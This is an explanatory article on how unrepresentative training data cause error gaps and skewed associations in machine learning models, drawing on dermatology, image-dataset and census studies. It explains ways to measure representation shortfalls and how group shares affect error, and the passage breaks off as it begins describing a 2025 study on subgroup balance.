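# Unrepresentative training data: how it biases machine learning models, and why diverse data is hard to find

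## What a model takes from its training data, and two meanings of bias

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that someone wrote out. For a model that classifies skin lesions, the training data would be thousands of photographs, each labelled with the answer the model should learn to give, "malignant" or "benign". A model's target population is the people or situations it will later be used on. Training data are unrepresentative when they are a poor guide to that population, for instance because some groups of people hardly appear in them or appear only in certain roles. A model trained on such data may work less well for those groups or repeat stereotypes about them. Researchers have found one problem or the other in medical software, face analysis, tools for assessing criminal defendants and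 image generators.

### How training weighs its examples

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a handful in a simple formula to billions in a large neural network. During training, a procedure runs examples through the model, compares each answer with the label and computes a penalty that grows with the size of the mistake. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats the process until the average stops falling. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of a lender with records of 1,000 past applicants. The lender might use 600 records to fit the parameters, 100 to choose between versions of the model, and 300 that were not used until then to test the chosen version. The finished model is the version that came closest, on average, to predicting who repaid.

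Common cases affect an average more than rare ones do. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training examples come from one group and 50 from another, and a change to the parameters would correct 20 mistakes in the large group and cause 10 new ones in the small group. The total number of mistakes would fall by 10, so training would keep the change. The error rate would fall by about two percentage points in the large group and rise by twenty in the small group. This can happen without anyone programming a preference for the large group, because that group supplies 95% of the terms in the average.

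Groups do not always compete like this. When the same features predict the same outcome for everyone, examples from the large group help the small one too. But scarcity can hurt a small group even without a direct trade-off, because the model has few examples from which to learn what is particular to that group. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom 5% are pregnant. Even if the dataset were a perfect random sample with the right share of pregnant people, the model would probably be less reliable for them.

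### Error gaps and skewed associations

People use the word "bias" for two different results of training. One is an error gap, a difference in a model's error rate between two groups. The other occurs when a model learns a skewed association from its data and reproduces it. An association is skewed when the link between a group and a role or trait is stronger in the data than in the reference distribution, the mix of groups that someone has chosen as the standard of comparison. For example, a search for "nurse" might return only pictures of women.

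Skin-lesion classifiers are the best-known medical example of an error gap. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of biopsy-diagnosed lesions from Stanford's clinics. They graded skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), and matched the patients with the darkest skin to patients with the lightest by diagnosis, age and sex. One classifier, DeepDerm, detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Another, ModelDerm, detected 41% and 12%. A third missed most cancers regardless of skin tone. Each group had fewer than fifty cancers, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance.

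Those programs are now old, and later measurements show smaller gaps. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled six studies using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen harmless lesion (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The pooled score was 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Consumer apps were wrong most of the time on every skin type in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (January 2026). The four apps tested, including ChatGPT, named the right condition 25.0% of the time on the lightest skin and 18.4% on the darkest, a difference of nine answers out of 136, which is too few to rule out chance.

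To find an error gap, a tester needs the correct answer for each case and enough cases from each group. A skewed association requires different evidence, because each output can be acceptable on its own. A picture of a woman in scrubs, for example, is a good answer to "nurse". To detect the skew, the tester has to count over many pictures and compare the result with a chosen reference distribution. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, found that four open models drew programmers as men 97% to 100% of the time and nurses as men 35% to 42% of the time. The nurse figures lean towards women if the reference is equal shares, but heavily towards men if it is a nursing workforce in which one person in ten is a man.

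Different models also lean in different directions. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, a comparison of three image generators, reports that women are 27.3% of senior physicians in adult critical care in the United States. DALL-E 3 drew women in 78.3% of its pictures of that job, Stable Diffusion 3.0 in 19.7% and Midjourney 6.0 in 9.3%.

Fairness research has a formal criterion close to each of these ideas. "Equal opportunity" requires a model to detect the same fraction of true cases in every group, which the dermatology programs failed to do. "Demographic parity" requires a model to give a positive answer equally often in every group, whatever the true answers are. A model that makes no errors meets the first criterion but can still violate the second. For example, skin cancer is more common in people with light skin, so a perfect classifier would flag them more often than people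 with dark skin.

Research on harms makes a similar distinction. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, distinguishes "capability fairness", meaning performance that is equal or justifiably different across groups, from "representational harm", which includes stereotyped portrayals. Unequal access to loans or jobs is a third category, "allocational harm". Poor performance can also lead to this kind of harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) gives the example of software that works badly for some people and is then used on videos from job applicants.

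The two kinds of bias need different remedies for the same reason that they need different measurements. Adding examples of a scarce group can close a gap in performance. When Daneshjou and colleagues trained DeepDerm further on their own balanced photographs, its AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.72 on light skin and from 0.50 to 0.74 on dark skin. The new training images and the test images came from the same clinics, so familiarity with those clinics' photographs may explain part of the improvement on both skin tones. Adding examples may not correct a skewed association, though. Doubling the number of women in a photograph collection does little to change what a model learns about "nurse" if the new pictures are also of female nurses. The collection needs different pairings of group and role, such as male nurses and female programmers.

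### Three ways for data to be at fault

Suresh and Guttag argue that the common diagnosis "the data is biased" is too vague to act on. In the 2021 revision of their framework, they list seven sources of harm: three in the data and four in how people build, test and use a model.

Some people may be missing, or almost missing, from the training data. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias and give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images widely used to train and compare image classifiers. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet was markedly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the photograph came from Pakistan or India.

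The records may also be complete and accurate but describe an unequal world, which is called historical bias. Word embeddings, for example, are lists of numbers that represent words. Software computes them from large bodies of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In these embeddings, "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men. These associations were present in the text, and embeddings computed from one decade's text carry that decade's associations.

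Measurement bias occurs when the recorded data is a poor stand-in for what the designers want to measure. For example, designers of software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime have no direct record of crimes, so they use arrests as the label. The same conduct leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily, so the label overstates crime among the people who live there.

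Suresh and Guttag show why the distinction matters with two imaginary colleagues at a hospital. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and sees that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her co-worker trains a model to rate job candidates from their résumés, using human assessors' ratings as the labels, and sees that it seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women's résumés, but nothing changes. The researcher's data had too few women, while the co-worker's data had ratings that disfavoured women, including the ratings of the résumés he added. Collecting more data changes who is in the sample, but not how they were measured. More records of the same world don't fix historical bias either, though a team can deliberately over-sample or under-sample parts of that world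 to get a different mix.

Real datasets tend to have several of these faults together, as in dermatology. Many skin-image collections use labels from dermatologists who saw only a photograph. When Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to label their images from photographs alone, the majority label identified 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. A developer who gathered more photographs of dark skin and labelled them this way would reduce the shortage of such images but add unreliable labels.

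It is also not always clear who or what is missing from the training data. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard collections of skin images lack both dark skin and ordinary complaints such as eczema and infections, because their makers were interested in cancer. They tested three existing image models and a fourth that they had trained on the standard cancer collections, fitting a simple classifier on top of each without changing the model's parameters. On the Stanford photographs, accuracy differed between skin tones by 0.10 to 0.18, and was lowest on the lightest skin for one model and on the darkest for another. The model trained on cancer images scored 0.62 on the lesions it was built for. On a collection made up mostly of other conditions, it scored 0.21 across seven categories, where guessing would give about 0.14.

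This does not overturn the 2022 result. Kunwor and colleagues fitted their classifiers on part of the same balanced Stanford set, so the models had already received examples of dark skin, and the earlier team had found that such examples close the gap. The test groups were also small, at 55 to 77 images each. The finding about diseases is stronger. It means that a developer who adds only photographs of cancers on dark skin will still have a model that fails a dark-skinned patient with eczema.

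### What "representative" can mean

The term "representative" has no settled meaning, although representative data sounds like the remedy for unrepresentative data. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the dispute over the term to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiær proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a sample could serve as an "approximate miniature" of a country. Some members thought the idea dangerous. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the term to the method of drawing a sample instead of the sample itself. A sample could then be deliberately unbalanced, as long as the statistician knew each person's chance of selection and could correct for it with weights.

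Three meanings of "representative" matter most for training data. A dataset may match the population, with each group's share the same in both. It may cover the population, with enough examples of every group to learn from, whatever the shares. Or it may contain equal numbers from each group. These can produce very different datasets. In census records of working Californians, which use nine racial categories, about 62.2% of people are White and 0.9% are Native American. A dataset of 10,000 people that matched this population would have 6,220 White people and 90 Native Americans. One that aimed for coverage might include at least 500 people from every category and fill the rest in proportion. One with equal numbers would have about 1,111 people from each category, which is over 5,000 fewer White people than in the matching dataset. The Stanford skin photographs are close to equal, with 208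 of the lightest skin types and 207 of the darkest. That is a sensible design for comparing error rates, but it doesn't reflect the mix of patients at any particular clinic.

Dataset creators often leave unclear which kind of representativeness they mean. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviews 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. The creators appealed to coverage in 66 papers and to a match with the population in 15, sometimes to both in one paper. In ten papers, they claimed that their data were representative without justification.

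The same two researchers used the Californian records to test how the choice of sample affects predictions. They fitted simple models that predict income from facts such as age, education and hours worked, each on a sample of 31,306 people, and tested them on the state's real population mix. A sample that matched the population gave an average squared error of 0.7915, almost the same as a sample five times as large (0.7912). A coverage sample, which favoured people unlike most others in the records, gave a higher error of 0.8321. But it brought predicted incomes for White and Native American people closer together, reducing the divergence between them from 0.240 to 0.164 on a scale from 0 to 1. This scale measures association, not error, and because real incomes differ between the groups, closer predictions are not necessarily better. A separate measure that takes actual income into account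 also improved, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, though it was already tiny. Another way of sampling for coverage reduced accuracy less (0.7989) but also narrowed the divergence less (0.214), so a team can choose how much accuracy to give up for closer predictions.

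## Deciding whom the data should represent, and measuring the shortfall

A dataset can have too few people of some kind only relative to a reference, which someone has to choose. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 photographs and wants to train a classifier for skin lesions. To measure the shortfall, its staff would name the target population, divide it into groups, choose a reference distribution, find out who is in the photographs and compute the gap. The final calculation is easy, but two careful teams can get very different answers from the same photographs if they make different choices in the earlier steps.

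### The target population and its groups

The clinic's target population could be the patients it sees now, or the patients of every clinic that will later use the model. Current patients are easier to count, but the wider population is the right one if the clinic plans to share the model. Dataset makers seldom settle whom their data should represent. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined the documentation of 16 public resources: 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. All 16 gave checkable details about where their content came from and mentioned an intended audience or use, but none specified that audience or use in a form that an outsider could check.

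The groups should be ones for which there is some reason to expect different results. For skin lesions, skin tone is an obvious choice because it changes how a lesion looks in a photograph. But broad groups can hide a shortage. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) studied faces in a public list of billions of links to captioned web images, which developers have used to train image generators. Women were more common among the younger faces and men among the older ones, so a count by gender alone would miss how few older women there were. Combining every category is not practical, however. Two genders, six skin types and nine age bands make 108 groups, so the clinic's dataset would have only about 93 photographs per group even if they were spread evenly.

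The boundaries of a group also affect the count. Skin tone varies continuously, so someone has to choose a cut-off. In the Stanford photographs used to test the dermatology programs, the share with darker skin is 32% if "darker" means only the darkest types, and 68% if it means all but the lightest types.

Race has no physical cut-off, and the United States census has changed its racial categories repeatedly. Racial categories are useful when the concern is discrimination, or when the only available reference is a census that uses them. Skin tone is more useful when the concern is what a camera records. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that recorded apparent skin tone because it considered ethnicity labels too subjective. The team used the Fitzpatrick scale but acknowledged doubts about its reliability. Zhao and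 colleagues also warn that racial labels can make social groups look like natural ones, and that recording gender as male or female treats those as the only possibilities. A dataset with only those two labels also cannot be used to detect a shortage of people who are neither.

### What to compare the data with

The clinic could compare its photographs with its own patient records, with the local census or with equal shares. The Economist's *Demographic skews in training data create algorithmic errors* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a face recognition system needs enough cases from each group to learn from, whatever the group's share of the population. A model that makes forecasts, such as which job applicants will succeed, needs shares like those in the population. The experiment on Californian incomes supports the rule for forecasts, since the sample that matched the population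 gave the lowest average error. Equal shares are better for comparing error rates, because they give every group enough test cases. The choice is more contested for image search, where people disagree about whether results should reflect the workforce at all.

A reference distribution can be skewed too. Medical researchers often compare the share of women in a drug trial with the share of women among people who have the disease. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* points out that the measured share among people with the disease depends on who sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis. If doctors' criteria for a disease are based on male patients, the records will contain too few women, and a trial with too few women will seem balanced. Similarly, if local doctors seldom refer darker-skinned patients to the clinic, its records will understate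 the need, and the shortfall in its photographs will look smaller than it is.

### Finding out who is in the data

The most direct way to learn which group people belong to is to ask them. Only the person can report an identity such as gender or ethnicity with authority. Errors come mainly from people who don't answer or who find no category that fits. Suppose 500 of the clinic's 10,000 photographs show darker-skinned patients, one photograph per patient. If half of those patients but only a tenth of the others decline to answer, darker-skinned patients will make up 2.8% of the recorded answers instead of 5%.

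Researchers usually can't ask the people in web images how they identify, so they have annotators judge by eye. This measures how a person looks to others, which matters if the concern is how strangers or cameras respond to them, but it is a weaker guide to identity. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had two people label 648 images of people by perceived gender and race or ethnicity. Their agreement on race was 0.654, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian, so counts of these groups depend partly on who labels the images.

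Only automatic classifiers can label hundreds of millions of images, but they make mistakes. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, assigns the right race to 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of non-White faces on its own test set. Such classifiers may therefore be least accurate on the missing groups that researchers use them to look for.

A classifier that is equally accurate for every group can still overcount a small one. Suppose a classifier sorts the clinic's photographs into darker and lighter skin and is right 90% of the time for each. It will correctly label 450 of the 500 darker-skinned patients, but will also label 950 of the 9,500 lighter-skinned patients as darker. The measured share of darker-skinned patients will be 14%, nearly three times the true 5%. If the true share were 40%, the same classifier would give a measured share of 42%.

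A team can correct this error if it knows the classifier's error rates. Let m be the measured share, s the fraction of the group's members that the classifier puts in the group, and f the fraction of other people it wrongly puts there. The true share is (m − f)/(s − f), which here is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.05. The team has to measure s and f on photographs like its own, because the error rates on someone else's test set may differ.

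In the web images studied by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, the measured share of male faces depended on the classifier. FairFace put it at 57% to 61%, and DeepFace put it above 70%. Because the team had nearly 80,000 faces, the sampling error was only about half a percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct a classifier's mistakes. It can also leave out images systematically. Fewer than half of the million links in the sample still led to a usable image, and the images that have disappeared may differ from those that remain.

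Some labelling schemes include an answer for cases that nobody can judge. Girrbach and colleagues trained their classifier to answer "unclear", which it did more often than the human annotators. Under the audit prompt in *MONET* (2026), a paper on an open image collection, a model is supposed to use "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. This avoids forced guesses, but the clinic should publish the share of unknowns alongside the other counts. The same prompt also calls for the average skin tone of the people in each image, so one very light and one very dark person would average out to a medium tone that neither has.

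### Computing the gap

Suppose the clinic uses its own patients as the reference distribution, and finds that 40% of them have darker skin but only 5% of its photographs show darker skin. Three measures describe this shortfall.

The representation ratio is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the reference distribution. Here it is 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, which means that the dataset has one-eighth of the darker-skinned patients it would have if it matched. The gap in percentage points is the difference between the two shares, 40 − 5 = 35. The third measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, combines all the groups into one number. For each group, multiply the reference share t by the natural logarithm of t divided by the data share p, then add up the results:

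0.40 × ln(0.40/0.05) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.95) = 0.832 − 0.276 ≈ 0.56

The divergence is zero when every share matches and grows as the shares differ more. Since p/t is the representation ratio, the divergence is the negative of the average logarithm of the ratios, weighted by the reference shares. The table adds two variations on the clinic's case.

| | Patients 40% darker-skinned, data 5% | Same data, compared with equal shares | A rare group: 1% of patients, 0.125% of data |
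|---|---|---|---|
| Representation ratio | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Gap in percentage points | 35 | 45 | 0.875 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.012 |

The rare group is as scarce, relative to its size, as darker-skinned patients are in the first column. Only the ratio shows this, because the other two measures shrink with the size of the group. The ratio is therefore the best of the three for finding underrepresented minorities. The gap in points is better for judging how much of the whole dataset differs from the reference. The divergence is useful for ranking several datasets against the same reference, but it doesn't show which group is underrepresented. It also becomes infinite if a group in the reference is absent from the data, and swapping t and p changes its value (to 0.33 in the clinic's case).

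If the clinic kept all its existing photographs and added only photographs of darker-skinned patients, it would need about 5,830 more to reach 40%. This differs from all the numbers above because each new photograph also enlarges the total.

No natural cutoff separates acceptable ratios from unacceptable ones. Medical researchers call their version the participation-to-prevalence ratio, and *Underrepresentation of women in cardiovascular disease clinical Trials* treats values from 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate. *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023* reports ratios for women from 0.59 in trials on irregular heartbeat to 1.44 in trials on obesity. The first is below the adequate range and the second is above it, so an average over all trials would partly hide the shortage of women in the heartbeat trials.

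### Where the pictures come from

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) reported the first widely cited count of this kind for image collections. Besides ImageNet, the researchers examined Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs, and identified the country of origin for roughly two million of them. Of those, about 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. Only 1% came from China and 2% from India. Each country had close to 18% of the world's people at the time, so their representation ratios were about 0.06 and 0.11.

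Newer collections, some of which hold more than a billion images, still lean towards rich countries. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) analysed Re-LAION, DataComp1B and CC12M, which developers use to train image models. They took English captions that mention one of 20 common things, such as a house or a flag, and used a language model and a database of place names to work out each image's country. Of the images they could place, 48.0% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America.

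Population may be the wrong reference for pictures of beaches, since some countries have no coast. For eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues compared Re-LAION with estimates of how many each country has. On average, 34% of countries had a representation ratio below two-thirds and 32% had one above 1.5. The United States consistently had too many images, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often had too few.

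More than half of the captions named no place, including 83% of the kitchen captions in Re-LAION, so the figures for kitchens rest on about one caption in six. The results also depend on how locations are identified. Nayeem and Rafiei matched captions against a list of country names, nationalities and cities, without limiting themselves to 20 things. They found that the United States accounted for 13.6% of DataComp1B and that Iceland ranked first in CC12M, with 10.2%. Basu and colleagues found the United States and the United Kingdom at the top of both collections. Iceland's first place is hard to believe and may be an artefact of the matching. On 5,000 captions labelled by hand, Basu and colleagues found that simple name matching identified 28% of the locations, compared with 93% for their own method.

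Both teams found that a country's share of the images closely follows the size of its economy, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.78. This pattern is much more reliable than any single country's percentage. A country's share is also a poor guide to how varied its images are. Re-LAION has more images from Norway than from Mexico, but the Norwegian ones are mostly mountains, bridges and scenery, while the Mexican ones cover a wider range of subjects.

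The measured mix of people in image datasets has changed less over time than one might expect. In 2021 The Economist reported that women appeared in 30% to 40% of the ImageNet and Open Images pictures that had a label for sex, and that only 5% of the recorded skin colours were "dark". In the newer web images, figures from the classifier FairFace imply that about 39% to 43% of faces are female, while figures from another classifier, DeepFace, imply less than 30%. Both labelled 50% to 60% of the faces White.

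### Which languages the text is in

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes free copies of large parts of the web. In its 2026 statistics, 29.7% of pages are on European web domains, 8.9% on Asian ones and 0.6% on African ones. Another 45% have addresses ending in .com or .net, which aren't tied to a continent. North America's recorded share is 1.6% because most American sites use such addresses.

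Language is easier to detect than location. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that in Common Crawl's July 2026 collection, 40.6% of pages were mainly in English, 1.3% in Turkish, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic. About 400 million people, roughly 5% of the world's population, speak Arabic, so its representation ratio is about 0.13. A survey by the firm W3Techs gave English 49.6% and Persian 0.9%. W3Techs counted websites and Common Crawl counts pages, so neither set of figures is wrong, but they don't show how many words are in each language.

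These counts also depend on software that predicts the language of each page. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers of 109 languages and language varieties label lines of real web text, then tested eight such programs. For many languages, the programs were less accurate than earlier tests had suggested. Most of the available training text for many smaller languages is religious, so a program may fail to recognise the same language in a forum post. The speakers sometimes disagreed too, and 60% of the lines that received two different labels were labelled as two kinds of Arabic.

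A language can also be too broad a group. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared American and British usage in six collections of training text and found that between 72% and 80% of the text leaned toward American usage. The comparison accounts for Indian and Nigerian English only by their resemblance to American or British English.

### Making a claim of diversity testable

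Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as diverse. Only 52.9% of the papers describing the datasets explained why the data needed to be diverse. "Diverse" could refer to the people shown, the weather, the writing style or the annotators. Even datasets that claimed the same kind of diversity could measure it differently. Two claimed diverse weather, but one used nine weather categories and the other used three.

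Zhao and colleagues ask dataset makers to define diversity before measuring it, as social scientists do with abstract ideas such as intelligence or trust. The makers should then choose observable indicators, state how they collected the data and explain what their method is likely to miss. Three-quarters of the papers the team reviewed discussed no such limitations. The team also rejects the common assumption that a large dataset is automatically diverse.

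Next, makers should show that their measurement is reliable. They can report how often annotators agree, or repeat the collection and see whether it produces the same mix. Agreement is a poor test when the aim is to capture differing opinions, because a majority vote removes them. Finally, makers should check that they measured what they meant to, for example by comparing the new dataset with older ones described as having the same kind of diversity. Nearly half of the papers instead cited a model's performance after training, but a model can improve by learning a shortcut in data that are no more diverse than before.

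The field seldom rewards this work, as Zhao and colleagues concede. Only 40 of the 135 papers had the dataset as their main contribution, and the rest had to divide their space between the dataset and a new model or method. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), published after Zhao's review, still finds that papers often do not make clear which kind of diversity they mean.

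## How a shortage of examples becomes a higher error rate

The number of training examples from each group is not enough to predict how well a model will work for that group. In some tasks a group can be almost absent from the data without harm, while in others a shortage makes the model much less accurate for it. The effect of a shortage depends mostly on whether the groups need different answers and whether the model can tell them apart.

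### Average error and group shares

A model's average error is each group's share multiplied by that group's error, added up over the groups. For two groups:

average error = (share of A × error in A) + (share of B × error in B)

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) starts from this sum. Training minimises it with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but when the model is used, each group's weight is its share of the target population.

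Suppose a model must give everyone the same number, and the right answer is 0 for 90% of people in the training data and 1 for the other 10%. If the model answers c, its average squared error is 0.9c² + 0.1(1 − c)², which is smallest when c = 0.1. The large group's squared error is then 0.1², or 0.01, and the small group's is 0.9², or 0.81. If the training data had equal numbers from each group, the best answer would be 0.5 and each group's squared error would be 0.25.

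Equal shares of the training data remove the gap here, but they raise the average error in the real population, which is still 90% one group, from 0.09 to 0.25. Error falls more for the small group than it rises for the large group, but the large group has nine times as many people. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect people.

Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help, because the best answer for a million people split 90 to 10 is still 0.1. Using absolute error instead of squared error would change the best answer to 0, which leaves the large group with no error and the small group with an error of 1. Minimising the larger of the two groups' errors would give 0.5, regardless of each group's share of the data.

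### When a group's share matters

That example was an unusually bad case, because the groups needed different answers and the model could not tell them apart. Often the groups need the same answer. For example, a model that reads handwritten digits can use the same rule for red and green ink, so red examples also teach it to read green digits. With 10,000 examples in total, whether 100 or 5,000 are green should make little difference.

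Medical tests often need different rules for different groups. Haemoglobin is normally higher in men than in women, so the cut-off for anaemia should be higher for men. If the records leave out the patient's sex and everything related to it, a model can learn only one cut-off. Training data made up mostly of men will pull that cut-off towards the men's level, and the model will flag too many healthy women as anaemic. As in the toy example, each group's share of the data determines whose rule the model comes closest to, and adding more records in the same mix won't improve it.

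If the records do include sex, the model can learn a separate cut-off for each group, and the accuracy of each cut-off depends on how many examples that group has. Suppose the model has to estimate the average level in each group from 100 women and 9,900 men. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, equals the spread of individual values divided by the square root of the number of people. If the spread is 1 unit in both groups, the standard error is 0.1 for women and about 0.01 for men. With 5,000 of each, it would be about 0.014 for both, which makes the women's estimate about seven times as precise and increases the men's error by only about 0.004 units.

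Many real tasks combine a shared rule with something particular to each group. Rolf and colleagues work through a case in which an outcome depends on several measurements in the same way for everyone, but each group has its own starting level. The expected squared error for a group is then

s² × (1 + 1/n_g + a term of about d/n)

where s² is the variation that no model could predict, n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total number of examples and d is the number of shared measurements. Everyone's examples help to fit the shared part, but only the group's own examples fit its starting level. With 100 examples, the group's scarcity adds just 1% to the unavoidable error. A tenfold difference in standard error can therefore matter very little when the model has only one thing to learn about the group. It matters more when the group differs in many ways.

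### How error falls as examples accumulate

Rolf and colleagues extend this reasoning to other kinds of model with a formula for the error of one group:

error of group g ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

The first term shrinks only with examples from the group itself, and the second shrinks with examples from any group. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data a team collects. σ² and τ² set the size of the first two terms for that group, and the exponents p and q set how fast they shrink. If p is 0.5, halving the first term takes four times as many examples from the group. If the groups share one rule, σ² is zero and only the total number of examples matters. The formula applies only to groups with some minimum number of examples.

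It also gives the allocation that minimizes average error across the population. If the exponents are the same for every group, each group's best allocation is proportional to (population share × σ²)^(1/(p + 1)). Suppose two groups make up 10% and 90% of the population, with equal σ² and p = 1. The exponent is then 1/2, and the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, so the small group should supply 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949), or 25%, of the examples. The table shows the first term for 10,000 examples with σ² = 1, in units of 0.0001.

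| Small group's allocation | Small group's error | Large group's error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, matching the population | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25%, the best for the average | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50%, equal shares | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Under these assumptions, over-representing the small group lowers the average error as well as the group's own. The first few hundred examples of a group reduce error the fastest, and the large group already has far more than that. In the toy example, by contrast, every step towards equal shares raised the average error. Some ways of adding variety also don't help. In the experiment on Californian incomes, training on a sample that favoured unusual people gave a higher average error than training on one that matched the population.

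Rolf and colleagues then used five real datasets to vary how much of the training set came from each of two groups, keeping its total size fixed. Over most of the middle range, the population's average error barely moved, even where each group's error changed considerably. The average did rise sharply at some extremes, such as when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than 20% of the images used to train a skin lesion classifier.

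The fitted formulas also varied widely between tasks. One task was to decide whether what is pictured travels by air or by land, with animals and vehicles as the groups. Almost all of the improvement came from a group's own examples, and p was close to 0.5. Another was to predict the star rating of a book review, with history and fantasy books as the groups. There p was 0.074 for history and 0.020 for fantasy, so ten times as many history reviews would cut the first term by only about 16%. The total number of reviews mattered more than the number from each group. In the skin images, older patients gained almost nothing from younger patients' pictures, but younger patients did gain from older patients'.

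A team could in principle fit the formula to a small pilot sample and use it to plan a larger collection. Rolf and colleagues tried this with 2,500 reviews from each genre, choosing the allocation that should minimise the worse of the two genres' errors. Averaged over ten trials, that error was lower with this allocation than with equal shares or population shares. But the recommendations varied too much for a pilot of this size to set an exact quota. For a new training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

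### Splitting an error gap into noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) offer a way to find out whether more examples would close a gap that a developer has already measured. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample, and divide its error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the facts in the records. Bias, in this technical sense, is the loss caused by the difference between the model's typical answer and that predictor's. Variance is the error caused by the model's answers changing from one training sample to the next.

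For squared error, a group's error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, so the error gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three terms. A similar sum holds for yes-or-no predictions, except that variance reduces error when the model's typical answer is wrong.

More examples from a group reduce the variance for that group. A more flexible model can reduce bias, and only new kinds of information about each person can reduce noise. In the toy example, a predictor that used group membership would be right about everyone, so the errors of 0.01 and 0.81 are entirely bias. The extra uncertainty about the 100 women's haemoglobin is variance, so data from more women would reduce it.

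Chen and colleagues applied the method to census records of 32,561 Americans, training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model wrongly classified 44.8% of the high-earning women as earning $50,000 or less, compared with 38.8% of the high-earning men. When the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between women and men in this error rate shrank by 40%. Their fitted curves suggest that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about four percentage points. The gap in the opposite error, predicting a high income for someone without one, would stay at about eight points.

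Part of the remaining gap seems to come from what the census recorded. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded facts explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories might help more than data on more people.

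In their second test, groups with fewer examples did not reliably have higher error. The test used the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%, had the lowest error. In a third test, on book reviews, the squared error in predicted ratings was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves suggested that collecting more reviews of books by authors of the less common gender could eliminate the difference.

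Training a separate model for each group could avoid the problem of conflicting rules, but each model would lose the other group's examples. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate models made more mistakes in both groups for this reason.

### What happens when only the mix changes

In December 2025, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues) reported a wider test on four datasets. The models had to predict whether a red or green handwritten digit was odd or even, whether a chest X-ray showed fluid around the lungs, whether a skin lesion was malignant and whether an online comment was toxic.

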